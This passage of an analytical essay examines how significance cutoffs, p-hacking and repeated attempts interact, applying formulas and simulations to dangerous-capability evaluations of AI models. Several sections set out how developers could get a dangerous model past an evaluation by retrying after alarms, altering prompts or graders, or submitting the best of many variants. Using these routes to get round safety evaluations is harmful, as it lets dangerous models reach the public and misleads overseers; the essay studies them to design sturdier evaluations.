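To limit that cumulative risk, the company would need a correction that works without knowing the final number of tests. The Bonferroni correction requires a known maximum, as *Online Control of the Family-wise Error Rate (FWER) for Multi-stage Platform Trials* (2026) explains for medical trials that keep adding treatments. *Online control of the familywise error rate* (2019) describes a generalisation called alpha-spending, in which the tester gives the *i*-th test a share γᵢ of the total α. The shares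 shrink fast enough that their sum never exceeds 1, however many tests are run.

If the shares are proportional to *i*⁻¹·⁶, one of the choices suggested for the medical trials, and the total is 5%, the false-pass limit is 2.2% for the first model's test, 0.055% for the tenth and 0.0014% for the hundredth. Ruling out a 10% success rate would then take 37 trials with no successes for the first model, 72 for the tenth and 107 for the hundredth. A safe model with a 2% success rate would have a 47% chance of passing the first of these tests, 23% for the tenth and 12% for the hundredth, so later models would need longer tests that allow some successes. The limit also tightens for later models whether or not they are more likely to be dangerous.

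A less strict approach controls the false discovery rate, which here is the expected share of passes that are wrong. In some versions, described in *Online control of the false discovery rate with decaying memory* (2017), the tester earns a larger error allowance by rejecting starting assumptions. Every pass would count as such a rejection. A developer could therefore test a series of obviously harmless models and use the allowance earned from their passes to apply a looser cutoff to a model that might be dangerous.

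## Did the debate over the 0.005 significance cutoff show that stricter cutoffs work?

The error rates above assume that testers run each evaluation once and accept the result. In 2017, the economist Daniel Benjamin and 71 co-authors proposed that a new discovery should count as significant only if its p-value, the probability of data at least as extreme if there were no effect, was below 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. Scientists have argued since then about what a stricter cutoff achieves when testers work around it. Most fields never adopted the change, so the evidence comes mainly from calculations, simulations and a few comparisons.

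### The case for 0.005

Suppose the researchers in a field test 1,100 ideas, of which 100 are right and 1,000 are wrong. The prior odds that an idea is right are then 1 to 10, roughly what the proposers estimated for psychology. If studies have 80% power, 80 of the right ideas will produce significant results. At a cutoff of 0.05, so will 50 of the wrong ones, and 50 of the 130 significant findings (38%) will be false. At 0.005 only 5 wrong ideas get through, which makes 5 false findings out of 85, or 6%. In general, the share of significant findings that are false is

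αφ / [αφ + (1 − β)(1 − φ)]

where α is the cutoff, φ is the share of tested ideas that are wrong, and 1 − β is the power.

The fall to 6% depends on keeping power at 80%, which requires samples about 70% larger, as the proposers acknowledged in a summary for the Center for Open Science, a non-profit that promotes reproducible research. With the old sample sizes, power would drop to about 50%. The field would then have 50 true findings and 5 false ones, so 9% would be false, but it would miss 30 of the 80 real effects it found before.

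The proposers' other argument was about the strength of a single result. Depending on the assumptions, data with a p-value of exactly 0.05 are only 2.5 to 3.4 times as likely if the effect is real as if it isn't. For a p-value of 0.005, the ratio is 14 to 26. With prior odds of 1 to 10, a finding at exactly 0.05 is about three times as likely to be false as true, and even a finding at exactly 0.005 would be false 28% to 42% of the time. The 6% is an average over all findings below the cutoff, many of which are far below it.

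Replication studies gave the proposal some support, but they did not test what happens once journals require 0.005. When independent teams repeated 97 psychology experiments, they confirmed 24 of the 47 findings with original p-values below 0.005, but only 12 of the 50 between 0.005 and 0.05. In experimental economics, the rates were 85% and 44%, based on only 16 studies. The original researchers had needed to reach only 0.05, so they probably had not pushed their results below 0.005 on purpose. Once journals require 0.005, researchers have a reason to push results below it, and the same p-value may become less trustworthy.

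Geneticists had already adopted a cutoff of 5 × 10⁻⁸ for studies that scan the whole genome, and the proposers credit it with helping to turn a field notorious for false positives into a reliable one. Benjamin explained in *Questions and Answers* (Benjamin, Esarey and colleagues, 2017), a written panel discussion, that geneticists had moved to much larger samples at about the same time and chose their cutoff mainly to correct for the huge number of tests in each study. Their success shows that a field can adopt and keep a far stricter cutoff, but not how much of the improvement came from the cutoff.

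### What if researchers aim at the new cutoff?

The statistician Harry Crane objected that the proposal left out p-hacking, the practice of trying several samples or analyses and reporting one that reaches significance. *Why "Redefining Statistical Significance" Will Not Improve Reproducibility* (Crane, 2017) divides p-values into sound ones, which come from a properly followed procedure, and hacked ones. Researchers can hack a p-value without intending to deceive anyone. A new cutoff doesn't change a sound p-value, but a researcher who worked a p-value down to 0.045 because the cutoff was 0.05 would probably have kept going if the cutoff had been 0.005.

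Crane adds two quantities to the proposers' formula. The hacking rate *h* is the share of all p-values that researchers have hacked, and the persistence ψ is the share of those hacked results that would still be significant at the new cutoff. The share of significant findings that are false becomes

[αφ(1 − *h*) + *h*ψ] / [αφ(1 − *h*) + *h*ψ + (1 − β)(1 − φ)(1 − *h*)]

The first term on the top line counts honest false positives, and the second counts hacked ones. The last term on the bottom line counts true findings. Nobody can measure ψ before the cutoff changes, but it has two limits. It would equal the share of hacked results that already fall below 0.005 if researchers hacked no harder than before, and 1 if every hacker adapted fully. Crane's "persistence parameter" π, which runs from 0 to 1, sets where ψ falls between those limits.

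If researchers have hacked 5% of 10,000 p-values, the other 9,500 tests produce 432 false positives and 691 true findings at a cutoff of 0.05, with the same prior odds and power as before. Adding the 500 hacked results makes 57% of the significant findings false. At 0.005, the false positives from unhacked tests fall to 43, but if all 500 hacked results remain significant, 44% of the findings are still false. With a hacking rate of 15%, the false share falls only from 75% to 71%.

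Both results, which Crane puts at the front of the paper, assume full persistence. The formula gives very different answers when hacked results persist less often.

| Cutoff | Hacked results that are significant | False findings if *h* = 5% | False findings if *h* = 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | all | 57% | 75% |
| 0.005 | all | 44% | 71% |
| 0.005 | half | 30% | 56% |
| 0.005 | a quarter | 20% | 40% |
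| 0.005 | a tenth | 12% | 23% |
| 0.005 | none | 6% | 6% |

The proposers predicted that the share of false findings would typically fall by more than half. In Crane's model, that happens if persistence is below about 47% when *h* is 5%, or below about 22% when *h* is 15%. They also suggested that replication rates might double. Doubling is harder when there is little hacking, because at an *h* of 5% the rate would have to rise from 43% to 85%, which would require persistence of no more than 15%.

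The stricter cutoff can make replication worse if it reduces studies' power. Crane assumes that true findings always replicate and false ones never do, so the replication rate is the share of findings that are true. If power falls to 50%, as it would with unchanged samples, the replication rate still rises from 43% to 51% at an *h* of 5% and a persistence of 75%. But at an *h* of 15% and full persistence, it falls from 25% to 20%, because the new cutoff removes many honest discoveries and none of the hacked ones. At that *h*, the stricter cutoff lowers the replication rate whenever persistence is above about 76%.

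A stricter cutoff can make replication less likely even without p-hacking. Miller and Ulrich consider studies with 60 people per group in a field where 30% of the tested effects are real and of medium size. If a replication has to meet the same cutoff as the original study, its chance of success falls from 76% at 0.05 to 54% at 0.005, because a real effect that meets the stricter cutoff once often fails to meet it again.

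### Do hacked results always get through?

Full persistence implies that hackers can reach any cutoff with no extra effort. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) ran simulations in *False-Positive Psychology* that help to test this. They generated 15,000 datasets with no real effect and analysed them as a psychologist might who was free to choose between two outcome measures or their average, add ten observations per group if the first test failed, control for gender, or drop one of three experimental conditions. The table gives the share of datasets in which at least one analysis was significant. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the persistence when the cutoff moves from 0.05 to 0.01.

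| Freedom used | Significant at 0.05 | Significant at 0.01 | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of outcome | 9.5% | 2.2% | 23% |
| Ten more observations per group | 7.7% | 1.6% | 21% |
| Controlling for gender | 11.7% | 2.7% | 23% |
| Dropping a condition | 12.6% | 2.8% | 22% |
| The first three together | 30.9% | 8.4% | 27% |
| All four together | 60.7% | 21.5% | 35% |

For an honest researcher, who makes a single test, the last column would be 20%. The share of false findings that persist rises as researchers use more of their freedom. But if they hacked as hard as before, most of their false findings would still disappear at 0.01. More would disappear at 0.005, though Simmons and colleagues did not simulate that cutoff. The stated error rate also becomes more misleading at the stricter cutoff. With all four kinds of freedom, the real rate is 12 times the stated one at 0.05 and more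 than 21 times at 0.01, although it is much lower at 0.01 in absolute terms.

Simmons and colleagues also p-hacked two real experiments. One appeared to show that listening to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" made students nearly a year and a half younger, with a p-value of 0.040. The team had collected about a dozen measures, checked the results after roughly every ten participants and controlled for the age of each student's father. The other experiment had a p-value of 0.033, so neither would have been significant at 0.005 without further p-hacking.

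In *Big little lies*, Stefan and Schönbrodt (2023) compared false-positive rates at the 0.05 and 0.005 cutoffs for twelve ways of p-hacking, using the most aggressive version of each that they thought plausible. False positives were much rarer at 0.005, although the reduction was smaller than the tenfold one that honest testing would give. Larger samples rarely helped. They also point out that the error rate depends on how many analyses a researcher would have been willing to try, not on how many it took. Similarly, a developer who is prepared to run an evaluation up to five times has a policy with a higher false-pass rate than a policy of running it once, even though some models will pass on the first attempt under both.

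These simulations hold the amount of hacking fixed. *Impact of redefining statistical significance on P-hacking and false positive rates* (Fitzpatrick, Gorman and Trombatore, 2024) lets it change. Its 2,000 simulated researchers decide how much effort to put into each study and how many hypotheses to test, and they imitate colleagues who publish more. When 80% of hypotheses were false, about 87.5% to 90% of published findings were typically false at a cutoff of 0.05. At 0.005 the figure was near 54%, close to the 52% for researchers who tested one hypothesis per study at 0.05. The researchers still hacked at the stricter cutoff, but hacking took more effort and they published less.

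The percentages are high partly because the simulation counts very small real effects as false. It also lets hackers retry only by drawing fresh data for another test. Real researchers can also drop awkward observations or search for a more favourable analysis, so they might adapt better. That limitation matters less for AI evaluations, because a developer who retries also draws fresh data.

How hard researchers would try to reach a stricter cutoff depends partly on their conscience. In the discussion by Benjamin and colleagues, the psychologist Eric-Jan Wagenmakers, one of the proposers, expected that researchers would have to "torture the data" to reach 0.005, and hoped that many would be unwilling to. Benjamin thought that researchers can easily justify a little p-hacking to themselves but that a lot feels like cheating. He conceded that the new cutoff could make things worse if researchers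 p-hacked to reach it. The economists Adam McCloskey and Pascal Michaillat have calculated a cutoff that accounts for p-hacking in advance.

Crane also assumes that hacked findings are always false. This overstates the damage, because some researchers hack their data in pursuit of a real effect. If half of the hacked findings were true, the stricter cutoff would lower the share of false findings at an *h* of 15% from 45% to 37% under full persistence, instead of from 75% to 71%. This improvement is larger but still far smaller than the proposers predicted, so the argument depends more on persistence than on this assumption.

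The hacking rate, *h*, is uncertain. Crane estimated it from the 97 psychology experiments, of which 36 (37%) replicated. The formula predicts that 62% would replicate without hacking, and a hacking rate of 7.5% accounts for the difference. Fitting the two bands of p-values separately gives estimates between 5% and 15%. Crane describes these as ballpark figures. Because *h* is a share of all p-values and not just the significant ones, hacked results make up a larger share of significant findings, reaching 60% when *h* is 15%.

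This method attributes the entire shortfall to hacking. Without any hacking, a replication rate of 37% could also result from an average power of 29%, or from prior odds of 1 to 27 with 80% power. If low power were the cause, a cutoff of 0.005 would raise the replication rate from 37% to 62% even without larger samples, but studies would detect only 8% of real effects instead of 29%. Low power can't be the whole explanation, because only about a sixth of significant results would then fall below 0.005, and nearly half of the 97 did. Some mixture of causes could fit, but the data from one replication project are not enough to separate them.

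### Weak evidence or bad incentives?

Wagenmakers and his colleague Quentin Gronau answered Crane in *Redefine Statistical Significance Part XI*, a post on their statistics blog, Bayesian Spectacles, and called the objection a red herring. The proposal's main point was that p-values just below 0.05 are weak evidence, and they said Crane had offered no argument against that point. They again challenged critics to find any published result with a p-value of 0.049 that provides compelling evidence of an effect.

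In a reply they printed in the same post, Crane said the paper had never disputed this. It had disputed the promises that false findings would fall by more than half and that replication rates would roughly double. Crane wrote that because hacking happens in real research, nobody can forecast the effect of a new cutoff without accounting for hacking.

Wagenmakers and Gronau are right that results near 0.05 are weak evidence, but that doesn't show what a stricter cutoff would do. A p-value of 0.004 is good evidence if the researcher ran only one test. But a researcher who runs twenty independent tests of nonexistent effects has a nearly 8% chance of getting at least one p-value that low. Wagenmakers and Gronau don't address this problem in their post. The proposers of the lower cutoff had acknowledged it elsewhere, and presented the cutoff as a complement to measures such as registering a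 study's plan in advance. Crane was right that their forecasts left out p-hacking, but the most striking figures in the reply rest on the opposite extreme, the assumption that a stricter cutoff stops no p-hackers.

The same two questions arise when a developer tests a model. A stricter cutoff requires stronger evidence from an honest evaluation. In the running example, a run with no successes is stronger evidence that the model is safe than a run with one success. Whether a stricter cutoff makes actual passes more reliable depends on what developers do after an alarm.

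### Justifying the cutoff or dropping it

Other critics thought that no single cutoff could suit every study. In *Justify your alpha*, Lakens, Adolfi and colleagues (2018) asked researchers to explain all their design choices, including the significance level. Researchers would consider the harm from each kind of error, the plausibility of the hypothesis and the sample size. According to the Leiden Psychology Blog's post *Justify your alpha*, which describes how the 88 authors wrote the reply, far too few researchers make this effort.

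Benjamin accepted much of this. He wrote in the panel discussion that when someone has to make a yes-or-no decision, the best cutoff depends on the cost of each type of error. He defended 0.005 as a way to help scientists judge how strongly the data count against a hypothesis. The proposers' summary likewise describes the new cutoff as a standard of evidence, not a standard for policy action. Deciding whether to release an AI model is a policy action, so citing the proposal isn't enough to justify using 0.005 there. A developer would have to base the cutoff on error costs and the base rate, as Kaur's rule does.

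In *Abandon Statistical Significance* (2017), Blakeley McShane, Jennifer Tackett and three colleagues propose dropping the cutoff and treating the p-value as a continuous measure, to be weighed together with earlier evidence, the plausibility of the mechanism, the quality of the data, and real-world costs and benefits. An audience member asked how this would work for medical treatments, where somebody has to decide. McShane and Tackett suggested that regulators could ensure accurate information and leave the choice to patients and their doctors. This seems a poor model for dangerous AI capabilities, since the people who could be harmed with a model's help have no say in whether a company releases it. Weighing several considerations together is closer to the approach of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which weighs test results alongside other evidence.

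Simmons and colleagues had already rejected a stricter cutoff as a remedy for flexible analysis. They argued that nobody can tell how large the correction should be without knowing how many choices contributed to a given finding, which nobody does. They added that an unclear rule for choosing the correction would give researchers another thing to adjust. They wanted researchers to fix a stopping rule in advance and report every measure and condition. Their objection has less force for retries because a developer can count them, though outsiders can do so only if the developer reports them all. Unlike Simmons and colleagues, Crane argued for fewer restrictions on how scientists support their claims, on the grounds that hacking is a natural response to overbearing rules.

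By 2026 the two sides had moved somewhat closer. Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, review ten years of reform attempts and find a limited consensus that researchers may use thresholds for decisions if they can justify them, but should report the strength of evidence on a continuous scale and not confuse significance with importance. A task force of the American Statistical Association took a similar position in 2021, defending properly applied significance tests and accepting thresholds chosen to suit the context.

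There has been no broad switch to the 0.005 cutoff to learn from. Patra and Jha cite an analysis of biomedical papers up to 2025, in which the share with at least one p-value of 0.05 or lower had stayed between 94% and 98% since 1998. Fitzpatrick and colleagues collected five reviews that applied the stricter cutoff to published clinical trials. Between 39% and 71% of the significant main results would have remained significant. These reviews show how many findings would lose significance, but not how many of those were false or what the researchers would have done under the stricter cutoff.

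A different reform, Registered Reports, has shown a larger contrast. Journals using this format agree to publish a study on the basis of its plan, before anyone knows the results. In psychology, 44% of such articles confirmed their first hypothesis, compared with 96% of ordinary articles. As Patra and Jha point out, the comparison doesn't show whether the difference came from less p-hacking, less selective publication or both. Researchers may also choose this format for their riskier ideas. Still, the comparison suggests that removing the reward for a significant result may do more than making such a result harder to reach.

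### From hacked findings to hacked passes

An AI developer's equivalent of a hacked finding is a pass obtained by retrying after an alarm, or by changing the prompts or the grading until the model passes. The hacking rate is the share of evaluations that end in such a pass. Persistence is the share of those passes that the developer would still have obtained under the stricter cutoff.

Take 1,000 models again, 100 of them dangerous, and suppose the developers of 10 of the dangerous models will get a pass whatever the cutoff. In Crane's terms, *h* is 1% and persistence is 100%. The developers of the other 990 models run the 50-trial evaluation once and accept the result.

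| Successes allowed | Dangerous models that pass | Safe models that pass | Passes that are wrong | Passes that are wrong with no hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 829 | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| 1 | 13 | 662 | 1.9% | 0.5% |
| 0 | 10 | 328 | 3.1% | 0.2% |

With hacking, lowering the number of allowed successes from one to zero makes a pass less trustworthy, even though each stricter cutoff makes a pass more trustworthy without hacking. This happens because half of the safe models that would have passed now fail, while all ten hacked passes remain. The same effect occurs in Crane's case of lost power.

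For the public, however, the number of dangerous models that reach the market is a better measure of harm than the share of passes that are wrong. In this example, the stricter cutoff still lowers that number slightly, from 13 to 10. The share matters more to a scientist reading a journal, who wants to know what proportion of its findings are false. A stricter cutoff could release more dangerous models if the extra false alarms made developers retry more often, but Crane's model excludes this possibility by keeping *h* the same at both cutoffs.

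Crane's assumption that hacked results are always false is a poor fit for developers. When only a tenth of models are dangerous, most alarms at a cutoff of one success are false, so most retries would be attempts to clear a safe model, and many of the resulting passes would be correct. On the other hand, developers could be more persistent than psychologists. A psychologist has to recruit more participants to get fresh data, whereas a developer can repeat an automated evaluation for the price of the computing time, and may see this as routine debugging rather than cheating. The cost of repeating a laboratory study with human novices would be much closer to the psychologist's.

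Because evaluations are easy to repeat, an outside evaluator with access to the model can also check a pass by running the same 50 trials again. A dangerous model that passed because of one lucky run among several has only a 3.4% chance of passing a single fresh evaluation with one success allowed. Scientists can rarely test a published finding so quickly. If the pass came from poor prompts, though, repeating the trials with the same prompts would not expose it.

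The consequences of an error differ even more. Simmons and colleagues regard a false positive as perhaps the most damaging mistake in science, because it wastes research and tends to stay in the literature. But other researchers can eventually correct it, and in Miller and Ulrich's comparison of the two significance levels, the heavier penalty for a false positive was only five times the value of a true positive. A false pass on a dangerous-capability evaluation could allow an attack before anyone retests the model, and correcting the result would not undo the harm. This is a good reason to set a strict cutoff in an honest evaluation, but also to avoid relying on the cutoff alone, since the ten hacked passes in the example would get through however strict it was.

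## How many retries cancel out a stricter cutoff?

After an alarm, a developer can repeat the evaluation from the start and leave the earlier result out of the decision. Suppose each attempt uses fresh trials, and the attempts are independent. If a dangerous model passes a single attempt with probability α, it sets off an alarm in all of *k* attempts with probability (1 − α)ᵏ. The chance that it passes at least once is therefore

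1 − (1 − α)ᵏ

The same formula applied to a battery in which one pass is enough, because a developer who can retry also needs only one pass. A safe model remains flagged only if it fails every attempt, so if a single attempt has a false-alarm rate of β, the rate after *k* attempts is βᵏ. Retries therefore make false passes more common and false alarms rarer, which is the opposite of what a stricter cutoff does.

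| Attempts allowed | False passes, one success allowed | False alarms, one success allowed | False passes, no successes allowed | False alarms, no successes allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4% | 26% | 0.5% | 64% |
| 2 | 6.6% | 7.0% | 1.0% | 40% |
| 3 | 9.8% | 1.8% | 1.5% | 26% |
| 5 | 16% | 0.1% | 2.6% | 10% |
| 7 | 21% | under 0.1% | 3.6% | 4.2% |
| 10 | 29% | under 0.1% | 5.0% | 1.1% |
| 20 | 50% | under 0.1% | 9.8% | under 0.1% |

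In the running example, lowering the number of allowed successes from one to none cuts the false-pass rate from 3.4% to 0.5%. Six attempts at the stricter cutoff raise the rate to 3.1%, and seven raise it to 3.6%. When both rates are small, the number of attempts that cancels a stricter cutoff is roughly the false-pass rate at the looser cutoff divided by the rate at the stricter one. About ten attempts therefore cancel a move from a significance level of 0.05 to 0.005.

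This comparison assumes the developer would have accepted the first result at the looser cutoff. If the developer would make up to seven attempts under either cutoff, the false-pass rate is 21% with one success allowed and 3.6% with none, so the stricter cutoff still prevents most false passes.

Factory inspectors call this procedure a resubmitted sampling plan. *Group Acceptance Sampling Plan for Re-Submitted Lots Under Generalized Pareto Distribution* (Mughal, Zain and Aziz, 2015) describes a producer who disputes the inspection of a rejected batch. The inspector draws a second sample of the same size and discards the first result. Mughal and colleagues credit the formula above for the batch's overall chance of acceptance to a 1997 paper by Govindaraju and Ganesalingam.

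### Why do the retries seem to help?

Six attempts with no successes allowed give 3.1% false passes and 6.6% false alarms. A single attempt with one success allowed gives 3.4% false passes and 26% false alarms. Both error rates seem to be lower with retries, which looks like an argument for letting developers retry.

Seven attempts do better because they use more data, up to 350 trials instead of 50. A safe model usually passes early and needs about 130 trials on average, but a dangerous one nearly always needs all 350. A single evaluation could match those error rates with far fewer trials. With 95 trials and four successes allowed, it would have 3.3% false passes and 4.2% false alarms.

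If the developer planned all 350 trials as one evaluation and allowed up to 17 successes, both error rates would be about 0.03%, roughly a hundred times lower than with seven separate attempts. The retry rule discards most of the information because one good run is enough to pass. Suppose the seven attempts produce 6, 4, 7, 5, 3, 8 and 0 successes. The model passes on the last attempt under the retry rule, but its total of 33 successes in 350 trials is more than 200 billion times as likely from the dangerous model as from the safe one.

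The loss matters most to outsiders, who may see only the final run and could get the same report whether it was the first attempt or the seventh. A clean run of 50 trials is 71 times as likely from the safe model as from the dangerous one. If readers learn that the run followed six alarms, the ratio falls to about 5, even if they don't learn the counts. If one model in ten is dangerous, the odds that this model is dangerous would be 1 to 636 after a clean first attempt, but 1 to 43 after six alarms and a clean seventh attempt.

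### Retries without a limit

As *k* grows, (1 − α)ᵏ shrinks towards zero for any α above zero. A developer who can retry without limit will therefore eventually get a pass for every model, however strict the cutoff. This eliminates false alarms, but the evaluation no longer separates dangerous models from safe ones. This case corresponds to full persistence in Crane's argument about p-hacking.

If a developer can retry until the model passes, a stricter cutoff only increases the number of attempts needed. That number averages 1/α, where α is the chance that a dangerous model passes a single attempt. The dangerous model takes about 30 attempts (roughly 1,500 trials) to pass when one success is allowed, and about 194 (roughly 9,700 trials) when none is. The difference could deter a developer from repeating a laboratory study, but probably not an automated test.

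With any fixed limit on attempts, a stricter cutoff lowers the false-pass rate. But the limit might not stay fixed. If the cutoff allows no successes, a safe model sets off an alarm in 64% of attempts, so developers would have good reason to ask for more attempts. Suppose they get as many as it takes to clear at least 95% of safe models.

| Successes allowed | Attempts needed | False passes | Most trials used |
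|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 21% | 100 |
| 1 | 3 | 9.8% | 150 |
| 0 | 7 | 3.6% | 350 |

The stricter cutoff still comes out ahead, although much of its advantage again comes from the extra trials.

Industrial statisticians set the cutoff and the number of attempts together. *Innovative Quality Determination by Integrating Process Incapability Index into Variable Sampling Plan* (Darmawan, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) presents plans in which a rejected batch can be inspected again, unchanged, a limited number of times. The plans use an index of how far production strays from its target, so lower values are better. In one example, a good batch must have a 99% chance of eventual acceptance and a bad one at most 5%. With two attempts, each inspection takes 80 items and the batch passes if its index is no higher than 0.7146. With three, each inspection takes only 68 items, but the limit falls to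 0.6695. The paper describes this change as slightly relaxing the threshold, but the lower limit is harder to meet. The maximum number of items inspected also rises, from 160 to 204.

### When the number of retries is uncertain

Outsiders rarely know in advance how many attempts a developer will make. The developer might run out of time, money or patience after any alarm. Let γ be the probability that another attempt follows an alarm. The dangerous model passes the first attempt with probability α. It passes the second if the first raises an alarm, the developer tries again and the model gets lucky, which has probability γ(1 − α)α. Adding up all the possible attempts gives a geometric series, whose sum is

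α / [1 − γ(1 − α)]

| Chance of another attempt (γ) | False passes if α is 5% | False passes if α is 0.5% | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.5% | 10 times |
| 0.8 | 20.8% | 2.5% | 8.5 times |
| 0.9 | 34.5% | 4.8% | 7 times |
| 0.99 | 84% | 33% | 2.5 times |
| 0.999 | 98% | 83% | 1.2 times |

The formula assumes that the developer completes a first attempt. If the first attempt also happens only with probability γ, the numerator becomes αγ, and the false-pass rates at γ = 0.8 are 16.7% and 2.0%. At γ = 0.99, the change is tiny.

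As long as γ is below 1, lowering α lowers the false-pass rate, but the benefit depends heavily on how easily developers can retry. Cutting α tenfold still removes most false passes when γ is 0.8, but when γ is 0.99, a dangerous model still has a one-in-three chance of passing after the same cut.

In the running example, with a γ of 0.8, allowing one success gives a false-pass rate of 14.9% and a false-alarm rate of 6.7%. Allowing none gives rates of 2.5% and 26%. So in this example, a developer who faces the strictest cutoff and often retries ends up with about the same error rates as one who allows a single success and accepts the first result, but uses far more trials.

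### A cutoff that allows for retries

If retries weaken a cutoff predictably, a regulator could set a stricter one from the start. But a correction based on how often people retry now may be too small, because they may retry more once the cutoff changes. In *Critical Values Robust to P-Hacking* (*Review of Economics and Statistics*, July 2026), the economists McCloskey and Michaillat derive a cutoff that accounts for this response.

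In the model, a scientist collects a sample, tests it, and may then collect another of the same size. A significant result brings a larger reward than an insignificant one. The scientist can stop at any point and report the best result so far, but resources may run out during any experiment, for example because funding ends, access to the data is lost, or a colleague leaves. Each experiment has the same probability γ of being finished before that happens. The model also appears in *Incentive-Compatible Critical Values* (2022), an earlier version of the paper.

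The scientist's best strategy is to continue until the first significant result or until the resources run out. An insignificant result can still be reported later, so the scientist loses nothing by continuing until a result is significant, when there is nothing more to gain. The formula above gives the false-positive rate among completed projects, with α as the single-test rate.

A stricter cutoff changes that rate in two ways. It makes each experiment less likely to succeed by luck, and it makes the scientist run more experiments on average. To keep the overall rate at a target α, McCloskey and Michaillat solve for the level α* that each single test should use:

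α* = α(1 − γ) / (1 − αγ)

With a target of 5% and a γ of 0.8, the cutoff α* is 1.04%, about one fifth of the nominal level. The stricter cutoff raises the average number of experiments on a nonexistent effect only from 4.2 to 4.8, so the extra retries do not undo the correction. The paper describes this as a Bonferroni correction that divides α by the average number of attempts people make under the new cutoff, though nobody has to observe that average directly. A γ of 0.9 would require a cutoff of about a tenth of the nominal level, equivalent to moving from 0.05 to 0.005.

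In the running example, with the same 5% target and γ, the rule would not allow a cutoff of one success in 50, which has a single-attempt rate of 3.4%, but would allow a cutoff of zero successes, which has a rate of 0.5%.

### Does one fifth apply to AI evaluations?

McCloskey and Michaillat based the figure of 0.8 on a review of 16 groups of medical studies that other researchers had followed from protocol approval to publication. Of 4,563 studies whose fate was known, 14.4% never started. Of those that started and were no longer running, 6.6% stopped before anyone could analyse the data. So about 20% of approved studies were never completed, which gives a γ of 0.8.

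For a developer, γ should be the chance of getting another attempt after an alarm. The medical figure is the share of planned studies that researchers finished, and the model assumes that every later attempt has the same chance of happening. That is a rough substitute even in medicine, because a scientist who has spent three years on a trial may find it much harder to fund a second one than the first.

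The figure is probably too low for automated AI evaluations, which are so cheap to repeat that γ could be close to 1 unless a release date or a company rule limits retries. McCloskey and Michaillat conclude that cutoffs should be stricter for teams with more resources and should become stricter as technology makes retries easier. They say their cutoffs aren't very sensitive to γ, but the range they give is only 70% to 90%. At 99%, the single-attempt level for a 5% target would have to be 0.053%, about a hundredth of that target. If γ reached 1, no finite cutoff would be strict enough.

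A developer could meet the 0.053% level by requiring 72 trials without a success. With a γ of 0.99, the false-pass rate would be 4.8% and the false-alarm rate 3.2%, but a dangerous model would go through about 95 attempts on average, or nearly 7,000 trials. A single evaluation of 89 trials also keeps both error rates below 5% if the developer accepts the result.

Kaur's broader reason for caution is that the methods of AI safety evaluation are less developed than those of the large, preregistered trials now required for new drugs. Medical researchers could be tracked from an approved protocol onwards, but estimating γ for AI developers would require a record of every evaluation they started, including those they never reported.

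The structure of the model applies to developers better than the number does, because a developer who reruns an evaluation also draws a fresh sample each time. The incentives are less similar. The scientist in the model gains from a significant result whether or not it is true, but a developer could suffer badly from releasing a dangerous AI model and might stop retrying once the evidence of danger starts to look convincing.

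A developer's reasons for retrying look more convincing when the cutoff is stricter. If the cutoff allows one success, a safe model would set off three alarms in a row only 1.8% of the time, so a conscientious developer should begin to worry after three. If it allows none, a safe model would set off three in a row 26% of the time, and the developer could sincerely blame bad luck. McCloskey and Michaillat point out that a scientist studying a real effect with a test that has 80% power will hardly ever need to retry. But a safe model has only a 36% chance of passing the strictest 50-trial evaluation, so even developers of safe models would retry often, and their retries would be weak evidence of anything wrong.

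### What counts as a retry?

The formulas describe a developer who draws a fresh sample and changes nothing else. McCloskey and Michaillat consider this the hardest form of p-hacking to detect, because the reported test is flawless in itself. A reader can rerun someone's analysis with different choices to see how fragile it is, but can't see the samples the researcher left out. Likewise, a reader of a clean 50-trial evaluation can't see that six earlier evaluations raised alarms if the developer left them out.

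A developer can also change the test, for example by using different prompts, a shorter time limit or a stricter definition of success. This can weaken the evaluation more than a fresh sample does because it changes α. Suppose the new prompts are worse at drawing out the capability, so the dangerous model succeeds on 5% of trials instead of 10%. With no successes allowed, its chance of passing a single attempt rises from 0.5% to 7.7%. The developer would need about fifteen fresh samples of the original test to get the same chance of passing.

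Some changes are justified because they fix real faults, such as a grader that counts harmless answers as successes. But developers look harder for faults after an alarm than after a pass, so they tend to find more of the faults that caused alarms than of those that caused passes. One useful check is whether the repaired test still raises an alarm for a model known to have the capability. This bias is not a concern for changes that make the test harder to pass, such as giving the model better tools.

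Changing the model is different again, because the new evaluation tests a different model. If the developer has removed the dangerous capability, the first alarm was correct, and the changed model should be tested separately. Resubmitted sampling plans exclude this case because, as Darmawan and colleagues explain, they assume that handling the batch again doesn't improve it.

Whether a retest is legitimate depends largely on how likely the change made before it was to work. Suppose the first alarm was correct, and the developer retrains the model and tests it once, allowing one success. If the retraining had a 50% chance of removing the capability, about 4% of the models that pass will still be dangerous. If it had a 10% chance, 29% will be. If the developer only changed the random seed, with a 1% chance of removing the capability, the retest is effectively another draw from the same model,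 and 82% of the models that pass will still be dangerous.

A retest therefore makes sense when the developer can explain beforehand why the change should remove the capability, for example because the developer took the relevant material out of the training data. The retest also needs tasks that the developer didn't use to guide the retraining. Otherwise the model may have learned only to do badly on those tasks. If several changes don't remove the capability, the chance that one of the resulting models passes by luck grows with each attempt, just as it does for an unchanged model.

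### Choosing among several variants

A developer may also test several versions of a model side by side and submit the one with the best result, which has the same effect as retrying after an alarm. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) documented this on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by asking visitors which of two anonymous answers they prefer. Some companies could test private variants there and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private variants in the run-up to releasing Llama 4.

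To measure the advantage, the team submitted two identical copies of one model under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error overlapped, so chance could explain the gap, and a company that published only the higher score would have gained from luck alone. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the site, but the experiment with identical copies needs little interpretation.

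Companies wanted high scores on that website, but in a dangerous-capability evaluation they would choose the variant with the fewest successes. If 27 variants were all equally dangerous and their results were independent, at least one would pass 60% of the time if the cutoff allowed one success, and 13% of the time if it allowed none.

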